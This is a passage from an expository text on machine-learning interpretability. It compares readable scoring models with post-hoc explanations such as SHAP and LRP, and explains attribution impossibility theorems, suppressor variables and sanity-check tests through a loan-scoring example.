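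Such a list also gives only a yes-or-no prediction, and CORELS counts a wrongly predicted arrest the same as a missed one. Angelino and colleagues warn against using these lists to make policy, because they leave out how serious each kind of mistake is and do not describe what causes crime.

### When a simple kind of model is hard to read

The examples so far are short, but weighted sums and rule lists can also be long. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that no kind of model is interpretable in itself. Lipton distinguishes simulatability, where a person can work through the whole model by hand, from decomposability, where a person can understand each part separately. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a compact neural network could be easier to follow.

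A linear model can also lose decomposability. To match a neural network's accuracy, it often needs engineered inputs, such as the logarithm of a borrower's average balance over six months divided by the credit limit. A loan officer can read the weight on such an input without knowing what one unit of it means. The neural network may use the plain monthly balances, in which case at least the labels on its relevance chart make sense. The external risk estimate in the five-line loan table has the same problem to a lesser degree.

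*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) calls one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about its predictions. On that definition, and under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, linear models and decision trees are provably more interpretable than neural networks. This result does not answer Lipton, because a loan officer would struggle with a sum of ten thousand terms that a computer handles easily.

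Rudin and Lipton disagree less than their titles suggest. Rudin holds that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and depends on the field. In 2025 Rudin described simple models as ones that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, which a linear model with thousands of terms would not. Lipton's objection still matters for comparisons of accuracy. If an analyst reports that a linear model was as accurate as a neural network, the linear model has to be one the loan officer could read.

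### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin's best-known argument is that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so any explanation worth keeping alongside the model must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in 10% of cases and the reader cannot tell which, they have no good reason to trust it in any particular case.

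This is a sound objection to a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first, such as the one ProPublica fitted to COMPAS's scores. The objection is weaker against explanations of a single case. For every applicant who has at least as many accounts as years in the job, the formula 3x₂ − x₁ gives exactly the same score as the loan network. For an applicant with no accounts and one year in the job, the formula gives 3 and the network gives 1. An officer who knew where the formula applied would have a simple and perfectly faithful explanation, though the lender would still need the network for everyone else. LIME fits local formulas of this kind, but the fit is usually approximate and the officer seldom learns where it stops working.

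LRP is different again because it only divides up the network's own output, so it makes no predictions that could disagree with the network's. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) gives the critics' view that any match between a post-hoc explanation and a black box's reasoning is a matter of chance. That cannot be true of LRP scores, because they are calculated directly from the network. But the scores can be badly incomplete, since a reader could not use them to tell the loan network from the formula.

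The choice of LRP rule can also reverse the sign of a relevance score. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that whoever provides an explanation can use this kind of ambiguity to pick the version that suits them, and that this is hard to detect. A lender in a dispute with an applicant has a motive to do so. If the lender instead uses a published scoring table, the applicant can recalculate the score.

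*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that local explanations are separate tools that can complement an overall understanding of a model. They can suggest hypotheses to test and draw attention to unusual cases, as long as researchers set limits on their use and validate them. This is a good defence of explanations for developers, who can run the tests, but a loan officer with one applicant and one chart usually has no way to run them.

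### Where the network looks

A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to a network but not what the network did with them. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a husky. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither map can explain why the network chose the dog. Researchers who show only the map for the correct answer hide this problem. The map may also look just as convincing when the network is wrong.

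The objection applies most strongly to maps without signs, and less to LRP's signed scores. In a table of loan data, the "place" is also a named column, so a bar for "years in job" is more informative than a bright patch of fur. But the bar still does not show whether every extra year improves the applicant's result, or only the first few, or only years that offset a large number of accounts. A GAM's chart for "years in job" would show the whole curve.

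Rudin thinks interpretable models are possible for images too. One design, by Chen, Li and colleagues, classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical parts from training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. The model calculates its answer from these comparisons, so they are a faithful explanation of it. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, point out that this changes the meaning of "interpretable", because the model is still a deep network and no one could work through it by hand.

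### Outside facts and extra models

Rudin also argues that people cannot sensibly combine a black box's score with facts it does not include, such as the seriousness of the current offence. A list of the model's inputs would solve part of this problem, because a judge could see what is missing even if the model stayed secret. Unlike a scoring table, though, the list would not show how much each input counts. The CORELS rule list is easier to read than a scoring table but less helpful here, because it has no points to compare the missing facts with. Experiments are needed to find out whether people actually combine information better with a readable model.

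Rudin argues that counterfactual explanations do not solve this problem either. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed a decision, such as $1,000 less debt. The smallest change in the data may not be the easiest for a particular applicant, who might find it easier to earn more than to pay off a loan. The lender would have to know how difficult each change would be for that applicant, which is hard to find out.

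The last argument for interpretable models is that a black box with an explanation gives an organisation two models to check instead of one. This is a burden when the explanation is a surrogate model with its own errors. But explanations can also reveal errors. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine, and concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this.

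Rudin's example of typing errors in COMPAS's 130-odd entries is about the number of inputs. A black box with five inputs would have no more typing errors than a table with five lines. Readable tables can also be filled in or added up wrongly. Angelino and colleagues mention a lawsuit over miscalculations of the Public Safety Assessment, a fully public score with only nine factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 9% of nine-entry forms will contain a mistake, a far smaller share than for COMPAS but one that still affects many defendants.

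### Why an accurate simple model may exist

These arguments would not persuade a lender that expected to lose a lot of money by giving up its neural network. Rudin therefore puts most weight on the claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data are structured, that is, arranged in columns with a natural meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models and correcting the data. In 2025 Rudin added that power engineers' comments on a logistic regression had helped the team find the problems in the data. This is one team's experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it shows how a readable model could become more accurate than a black box.

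Rudin's general explanation relies on the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of a murder. If h* is the best model and L measures error, the set contains every model h for which

L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

where ε is a small difference that the analyst is willing to ignore. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, uses this set to define the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Interpretability costs accuracy only if the Rashomon set contains no interpretable model. Whether it does is a fact about a particular dataset, so nobody should assume a cost in advance.

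The models in the set can be very different. Rudin and colleagues trained several kinds of model on FICO's loan data, and their accuracy was similar. They then scrambled one column at a time and measured how much each model's error grew. The additive model in the last row is interpretable.

| Model | External risk estimate | Inquiries in last six months | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
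| Boosted decision trees | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | +1% | +8% | 0% |

Logistic regression depended heavily on how much of their credit limit people were using, but the additive model barely did. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of either model would therefore give an officer a poor idea of what matters for default in general.

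*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. Suppose each model has a single weight, which can be any number in the complex models but must be a whole number in the simple ones. Every number is within a half of some whole number, so any range wider than 1 contains a whole number. If only weights between 2.3 and 2.6 predict well, none of the simple models do. If all weights from 1.4 to 4.7 predict about equally well, they include the simple models with weights 2, 3 and 4.

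With many weights or curves, the proof replaces the interval with a region in a space of models. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. If balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as balls. Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for decision trees, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones. For FICO's data, they found a tree with only seven end points that was about as accurate as their black boxes.

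The set of good models is likely to be large because outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Whether a borrower repays, for example, may depend on losing a job or falling ill after applying. When outcomes are noisy, a model's error depends more on which cases happen to be in the data, so a model that fits the training cases well is more likely to fail on new ones. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that analysts who notice this restrict their search to simpler models. Good models make up a larger share of this smaller class, because enlarging a class adds bad models much faster than good ones.

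This argument makes an accurate simple model likely, but does not guarantee one. Rudin and co-authors have proved the link between noise and large Rashomon sets only in specific cases. The ball argument also depends on δ, because even a large set may contain no readable model if the nearest one is far away. A model can also be mathematically simpler without being readable to an officer. For example, a 40-line table is simpler than a neural network but would be tedious to use at a desk.

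Noise also depends on which inputs the lender has. If a bank adds three years of card transactions, some defaults that looked random may become predictable, perhaps through patterns that only a complex model can use. Analysts can turn such patterns into readable columns, but they risk creating the engineered inputs that Lipton describes.

Rudin's conclusions have become firmer. The 2018 paper suggests that a large Rashomon set "probably" contains interpretable models. In a 2025 essay, Rudin held that the Rashomon effect eliminates the trade-off on noisy problems, and that neural networks cannot do much better there. Rudin accepts in the same essay that neural networks dominate in images and language, where the right answer is hardly ever random; for example, a picture of a chair always contains a chair. The theory gives reason to expect that simple models will often do well on noisy tabular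 data, but only a measured comparison can show whether a neural network would beat them on a particular dataset.

Grote and Buchholz agree that nobody has proved a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and they accept Rudin's solution for structured data with meaningful inputs. They doubt that it extends to the areas where machine learning has brought the largest benefits. For AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, they think accuracy should take priority because researchers can check the predictions in a laboratory. A lender cannot check its prediction about an applicant it has refused.

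### What interpretable models cost, and two proposals

Rudin acknowledges that organisations might still prefer black boxes. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but would struggle to sell a three-rule list that anyone can copy. Interpretable models also take more work. Somebody who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable and build meaningful inputs, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Faster algorithms have since cut the computing time to seconds or minutes for many problems, but building these models still requires expertise.

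Secrecy may be legitimate if it stops people from gaming a model. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be hard to game, because the steps that raise it should also make someone a better borrower. Lipton gives a counterexample from American credit scores. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which does not make them more able to repay.

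Because a seller's profits depend on secrecy, Rudin does not expect the market to solve the problem and proposes two rules. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model that performs as well exists. The milder rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin warns that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful models, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they release to the public.

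The ban would be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to decide how small a difference in performance to ignore, and someone would have to search hard for an interpretable model, which a company that sells black boxes has little reason to do. The company would have little reason to search hard under the reporting rule either, but anyone who could build a better interpretable model from the same data could challenge a weak effort.

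Both rules also make preserving the model's accuracy the priority. Fazelpour argues that a more accurate model doesn't always lead people to better decisions, partly because the outcome in the data is often only a stand-in for what the organisation cares about. A less accurate model can therefore lead to better decisions. For example, a bank that reported only test accuracy could justify a black box by a half-point advantage that disappeared once its loan officers began to override the predictions.

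## What has been proved about relevance scores and linear coefficients

In the loan network, basic LRP gave the two open accounts a relevance score of −2, but closing both left the applicant's score unchanged. One example cannot show whether such failures are rare or a general weakness of the methods. Researchers have proved several general results, each under its own conditions, and some also apply to models simple enough to read.

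### Relevance scores and changes to an input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds when an input changes. Their proof covers every method that is both complete and linear.

A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the model's output for the case minus the model's average output for the baseline. It is *linear* if it scores separate effects separately, so that each input in a basic GAM gets the score its own curve would get alone.

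Such properties cause trouble, although analysts often cite them as reasons to trust a method. For example, suppose two lenders score applicants on years in the current job. Model A adds half a point for every year. Model B adds a point for each of the first three years and subtracts a point for every year after that.

| Years in job | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
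| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Both models give an applicant with four years in the job a score of 2 and the baseline applicant a score of 0, so by completeness the relevance score for years must be +2 in both cases. But another year in the job would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. Someone who sees only "years in job: +2" cannot tell which model produced it.

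The general proof uses the same idea. A flexible model can combine any behaviour near the applicant with any relevance score, because it can bend further away, where the baseline lies, to produce that score. Linearity lets the proof deal with one input at a time, because the curves for the other inputs cannot affect that input's score.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any rule that uses relevance scores alone to decide whether a model's output would rise or fall. If the rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model whose output would rise, it is right at most 20% of the time for some models whose output would fall. These two worst-case rates add up to no more than 100%, which a coin toss also achieves by being right half the time in each case.

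The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the reader is asking about, which it nearly always does. The class of models must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere.

This means that a loan officer cannot conclude from a positive bar that more of the input would help, or from a missing bar that the input is irrelevant. Model B gives an applicant with six years in the job a score of 0, the same as the baseline, so the chart would show no bar for years even though each further year lowers the score by a point. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in a published study of clinical trials, which had concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero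 had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment affects survival.

The failures also occur outside contrived pairs of models. Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the number a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the relevance score and the model's slope had opposite signs in between a quarter and a half of cases.

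The plain gradient does better on this question, because it gives the right direction for any small enough change. The theorem doesn't cover the basic LRP rule either, since in a ReLU network that rule is the gradient times the input. But both can be wrong about larger changes, as they were in the loan network.

A GAM protects the officer from this mistake only if the officer sees its curves. If the software showed only a bar chart of the applicant's points from each curve, the officer would have the same problem as with the neural network.

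Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model on changed inputs to find out. To discover whether a model responds to an input at all, an analyst can try n random values near the applicant's. If the output responds, the chance of detecting it is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is how far the input may move, ε is the smallest change in the output worth detecting, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply when several inputs can change together: for ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a chance of just over 90%. An officer's question is usually much narrower, such as what happens if the applicant closes one account, and a single run answers it.

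### Rankings when inputs are correlated

Managers may also want to know which inputs matter most to a model overall. Analysts often answer by averaging the size of each input's SHAP scores over many applicants and ranking the inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that such a ranking cannot have all of the following properties when equally good models disagree about a pair of inputs:

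- It is faithful, so an input that matters more to a model ranks higher.
- It is stable, so the ranking stays the same when somebody retrains the model.
- It is complete, so it puts one input above the other in every pair.

(This sense of "complete" has nothing to do with scores adding up. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both.)

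The four-line proof starts with two good models, one that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking has to put one of these two features first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But that model relies more on the debt ratio, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The theorem needs only one assumption, that there are two models that rank the two inputs in opposite orders. This is a specific form of the Rashomon effect, and it is likely when the inputs are correlated, because either can stand in for the other. The Lean check doesn't establish whether the assumption holds for a particular dataset, so an analyst still has to find out. The paper describes its formulas for how strongly a model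 favours one input over another as order-of-magnitude predictions, and they rest on further assumptions about training.

A ranking of correlated inputs can be stable if their effects on the outcome differ enough. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, two inputs swapped places in about half of comparisons between retrained models when their effects were equal, and never when one effect was three times the other. The paper's results conflict for smaller differences. With effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the swap rate is 48% in one table and 0% in another. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

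The proof applies to simple models too, because it does not depend on how complicated a model is. Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, is an extreme case. It tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others, so income might get all the weight in one version of a model and none in the next. Building a five-line scoring table requires the same kind of choice. An algorithm that always finds the single best table, such as RiskSLIM, gives the same result from any random starting point, but may well give a different one when next year's data arrive. The officer can then read both tables correctly and still get different accounts of which inputs matter.

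How much this matters depends on how the organisation uses the ranking. If a bank bases a refusal on a model that relies on income, income is a true reason for that refusal, even if a retrained model would have relied on the debt ratio. But if a manager concludes that income matters more than debt for repayment in general and changes the bank's policy, the new policy may rest on a ranking that would change if the model were retrained.

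Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least 25 models, averaging their importance scores and reporting a tie when two inputs cannot be separated. In their simulations, this cut the rate of swaps from 16–19% to 3–4%. A lender could then report that income and the debt ratio were jointly the main factors. However, the average describes all the models, and the lender uses only one. If that model relies almost entirely on income, the tie misrepresents how it reached its decision.

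### LRP rules that lose information about later layers

LRP has another weakness when it uses the positive-only rule. The layers nearest the output determine the network's answer, so an explanation should change when those layers change. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that, under this rule, the influence of those layers on the relevance map fades as the network gets deeper.

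Suppose a network has two units in every layer. In each layer, the left unit passes 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right one. The right unit passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. LRP explains the answer "fraud" by starting with all the relevance in the top left unit, and "genuine" by starting with all of it in the top right unit. The table shows how much relevance ends up on the left.

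| Layers passed | Explaining "fraud" | Explaining "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 57.1% | 57.1% |

After ten layers, the explanations for opposite answers are practically identical. Each layer mixes the relevance a little more, and because no share is ever negative, nothing can undo the mixing. In mathematical terms, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix Z⁺ of non-negative shares, and the product of many such matrices approaches a fixed pattern c times a row of numbers γᵀ:

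Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ … Zₙ⁺ → c γᵀ

For any relevance v that enters at the top, the result is c multiplied by the single number γᵀv. The later layers can therefore change the map's strength or sign, but not which inputs stand out.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit as the network gets deeper, and the units in a layer to pass relevance to some of the same units. Fully connected layers, the usual kind in networks for business tables, meet the second requirement. In image networks, each unit covers only a small patch, so relevance mixes more slowly. Sixt and colleagues measured this mixing by starting LRP from random relevance values and comparing the resulting maps. Even in a six-layer network, the positive-only rule produced maps with a typical similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means the same pattern.

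They also tested rules that keep some negative contributions. The alpha-beta rule multiplies positive shares by α and negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule. VGG-16 and ResNet-50, in the table below, are standard image networks.

| LRP variant | Does it keep information about later layers? |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | Yes |
| Positive contributions only | No |
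| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | No, in tests |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Partly on VGG-16, much less on ResNet-50 |
| Basic rule near the output, alpha-beta below | Partly on VGG-16, no on ResNet-50 |

The last row shows the kind of combined rule that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended for image networks. With this rule, the later layers of VGG-16 could still make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker, but they could not change the details within a region. High values of α and β preserve more information but make the maps noisy. DeepLIFT, a related method that lets positive and negative relevance affect each other as they are passed back through the network, passed every test. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients do not have this problem because they don't change the rules for passing values back.

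The theorem does not apply to the epsilon rule, which keeps negative contributions, but the gamma rule should have the same problem when γ is high. The danger for a fraud analyst is being shown a chart that would look much the same whichever answer the network had given. The analyst cannot detect this from one chart, but a developer can by producing charts for both answers.

Some maps of this kind still highlight sensible parts of an image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that they represent the information the network took from the input and should not be read as scores for each input. A developer could use them to see what that information is, but a lender needs to know which facts counted for or against an applicant.

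### A large weight on an input that predicts nothing

The weights of a linear model are not estimates and need no special method to extract, so they are completely faithful to the model. People can still draw false conclusions from them. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors. One records a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance:

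x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second sensor's reading from the first's, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The second sensor therefore gets a weight of −1, equal in size to the first sensor's +1, although its reading contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a *suppressor*, because the model uses it to remove noise from another input.

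The same thing can happen in a bank. Suppose a model estimates applicants' regular monthly pay from last month's payment from their employer and any one-off bonus it included. Suppose also that bonuses are equally common and equally large at every level of regular pay. The best formula is payment minus bonus, so an applicant who received $3,500, including a $500 bonus, has regular pay of $3,000.

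Bonuses in this example are unrelated to regular pay, but a manager who sees a weight of −1 on them might conclude that people who get bonuses tend to have lower regular pay, and start to treat a bonus as a warning sign. A manager who checks the data and finds no relationship might instead delete the column as useless, and the model would then overestimate the regular pay of everyone who had received a bonus. Turning down a bonus would not help an applicant, because the payment would fall by the same amount and the estimate would stay at $3,000.

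The correct reading is only that, among people who received the same total payment, those with a larger bonus have lower regular pay. This is obvious here because the columns have clear names. With 20 correlated columns from a credit bureau, few managers could work out which ones the model uses to correct the others.

The size of a weight can be as misleading as its sign. In another example from the 2013 paper, one input has a correlation of 0.83 with the outcome and the other has one of 0.04. The best linear model raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the uninformative input twice the weight of the informative one.

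### Relevance scores share the problem

Post-hoc methods have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the exact scores that popular methods give in a two-input problem with a suppressor. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, the gradient and the standard form of LRP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise in the two inputs was correlated. Counterfactual explanations also included changes to the suppressor.

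In the bank example, suppose the average applicant received $3,200, including a $200 bonus. SHAP would give the applicant with the $500 bonus +300 for the payment and −300 for the bonus. The applicant's regular pay is average, but the loan officer would see two large bars pointing in opposite directions.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already reported that many popular methods performed poorly on artificial data in which the researchers knew which inputs were related to the outcome. The problem also occurs in non-linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example in which the outcome depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign, and gradients, LIME and a common version of SHAP all give a non-zero score to a third input that contains only noise.

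Some methods give suppressors a score of zero by using the data as well as the model. The *pattern* method, from the 2013 paper, measures how each input varies with the model's output. Estimated regular pay is unrelated to bonuses, so the bonus gets a score of zero. A chart of the average estimate for applicants with no bonus, a small bonus and a large one would show a manager the same thing as a flat line. Wilming and colleagues warn that such charts can mislead when inputs interact.

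A score of zero can also mislead. If a clerk types $50 instead of $500 for the bonus, the model overestimates the applicant's pay by $450. An officer who had learned that bonuses don't matter would have no reason to check that entry. SHAP's score of −300 better reflects how the model uses the bonus, though the pattern method's zero is a better guide to whether bonuses are related to pay.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) treat the non-zero scores as a serious fault because people use explanations to draw conclusions about the world. They argue that for most such purposes an input should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically related to the outcome. This requirement is reasonable for a scientist looking for causes of a disease but wrong for someone checking a model's calculation, who needs to see every input that affects the result.

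This criticism applies equally to interpretable models. A GAM's curve for bonuses would slope downwards, and a scoring table might deduct points for them. A shorter model has fewer inputs to investigate, but any of them could be a suppressor.

Fairness checks are especially easy to get wrong. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to determine whether a patient's reading is unusually high for that age. An auditor who saw a large weight on age might conclude that the model discriminates by age. If the developers then removed age, the model would tend to overestimate the risk of older patients whose readings are normal for their age.

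These proofs use inputs with no relation to the outcome, and Wilming and colleagues do not expect such inputs to be typical of real data. A real suppressor usually carries a little information of its own about the outcome, so its correct score is unclear.

### From worst cases to a deployed model

A worst-case proof shows that a method is not guaranteed to work for every model in a class, but its scores for a particular model may still be correct. For example, if a bank's network behaved like model A, which is a straight line, a reader could correctly infer from a relevance score of +2 for four years in the job that each year adds half a point.

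Training might favour such well-behaved models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on real data. They used five tables, one about credit approval, and three sets of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and drew 20 test cases. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the relevance scores had predicted how the network would respond. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tables, possibly because the networks were nearly linear over such short distances. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

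These results make chance an unlikely explanation for SHAP's failures, but they come from small networks and one kind of question, so a bank that wants to know about its own model has to test it. It can change inputs and compare the model's actual response with the bars, retrain the model a few times to see whether the ranking holds, and plot each important input against the outcome to look for suppressors. An officer with a single chart can't run these tests, so the bank would have to run them before giving officers the charts, and again whenever it retrained the model.

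## Computer tests of whether relevance scores are faithful

Researchers have no known correct relevance scores for a neural network to compare against, so they test a method's scores indirectly. They change the inputs, the network or the training data in a known way, then check whether the scores are consistent with the result. Most of these tests use images because many of the methods were first developed for them.

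### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

In a deletion test, a program removes the input with the highest relevance score, runs the model again and records the new output, then repeats this with the next input, and so on. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly at first. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, an insertion test starts from something like a blurred image and adds the highest-ranked parts first, and the output should rise quickly if the scores are faithful.

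A network needs a value for every input, so "removing" an input means replacing its value with another. In the loan network, the applicant with two accounts and one year in the job has a score of 1. Basic LRP ranks years first (+3, against −2 for accounts), while the positive-only rule ranks accounts first (+0.67, against +0.33 for years). The table shows the score as the program replaces one input and then the other, using either zeros or the values of an average applicant (one account, three years).

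| Order of deletion | Replaced with zeros | Replaced with average values |
|---|---|---|
| Years first (basic LRP) | 1, then −2, then 0 | 1, then 5, then 4 |
| Accounts first (positive-only LRP) | 1, then 1, then 0 | 1, then 2, then 4 |

When inputs are replaced with zeros, basic LRP does much better, because the score drops by three points at the first step. When they are replaced with average values, the score rises instead. It rises more slowly for the positive-only rule, so that rule does better on the same test, even though it hides the penalty for excess accounts. Basic LRP measures relevance from zero, and it does well when the test also uses zero as its baseline.

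The replacement can also create a case unlike any the network was trained on. If a program replaces the age of someone with 20 years in the job with that of a school-leaver, the output may change because the combination is absurd, not because age mattered. Images have the same problem when a program covers part of them with a grey square. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, filled the gaps with a blurred copy of the same picture to keep it closer to a real photograph, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

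A deletion test also checks only the order of the inputs. If a method doubled every score, the result would be the same, so the test cannot show that a bar has the right length. And it favors methods that themselves work by deletion, such as RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the output changes. LRP never changes the input, so a good result for LRP is more informative.

LRP has had several good results. In tests by Binder and colleagues, several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, compared 12 methods on five networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They added random noise to each photograph many times and kept only the stable pixels, those that remained among the highest-ranked.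 They measured how many pixels were stable, how far the network's confidence fell when those pixels were deleted, and, in a grid of several photographs, how much relevance was assigned to the right one. LRP and RISE had the best balance across these measures. However, this result applies to the filtered scores, and a loan officer would normally see the unfiltered ones.

It is also unclear how far such rankings carry over to other networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image networks, using the same data and settings. The methods that did best on convolutional networks, the older design for images, often did not do best on transformers. On one common measure of faithfulness, the methods scored almost the same. The methods that put the most relevance inside a box around the object lost much of their apparent advantage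 when the researchers used the object's exact outline instead. The researchers could run a transformer version of LRP on only one of the eight networks, so the benchmark provides little evidence about LRP itself. But it suggests that a lender should not choose a method for a small network on loan data just because that method came first on photographs.

### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation of a network should change if the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input. After each step they recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original. A map that stays the same throughout cannot help anyone find errors in the network, because a network that had learned nothing would produce the same map.

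Suppose, for example, that someone changes the output weight on the loan network's penalty unit h₂ from −2 to +2, so that excess accounts earn points. For the same applicant, the basic LRP score for accounts changes from −2 to +6, and the score for years changes from +3 to −1. The positive-only scores change from +0.67 to +4 for accounts and from +0.33 to +1 for years. In these scores, accounts still come first and both bars still point the same way, although the network now rewards excess accounts instead of penalising them.

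Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on a large ImageNet network and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative values as it works backward through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

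Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In maps of a bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and mostly the same pixels had large scores. But the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. Someone comparing the maps by eye would have missed this change. The finding also applies to basic LRP, which gives the same scores as gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases.

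In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Because the labels were random, the network could not learn anything general about its subject. If a network trained on scans with random diagnoses produced maps that looked the same as those of a properly trained network, the maps could not be explaining anything about disease. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

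Binder and colleagues replied that the test is flawed. Most of them had helped develop LRP, and several LRP variants do badly on the test, but their arguments don't depend on their involvement with LRP.

One argument is that the test favors noisy maps. Two maps of random dots have almost nothing in common, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get nearly the best possible result. Binder and colleagues proved a version of this for SSIM, a widely used measure of image similarity. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they pass the test.

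The other argument is that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised an image network above its twelfth layer, LRP still gave little relevance to the surface of a lake or to grass. If the lower layers pass on no information about the grass, the upper layers cannot use it, whether their weights are trained or random. Randomisation may also change the network less than is assumed in the test. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, the scores for the 1,000 possible answers were still clearly correlated with the original scores after some layers were randomised.

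The result of a test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests in which each image contained two objects and training determined which one the network had to recognise. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed because they highlighted the right object. When an image contains only one object, a map of its outline is roughly right for any network that recognises it, so the original test may have been too strict for guided backpropagation.

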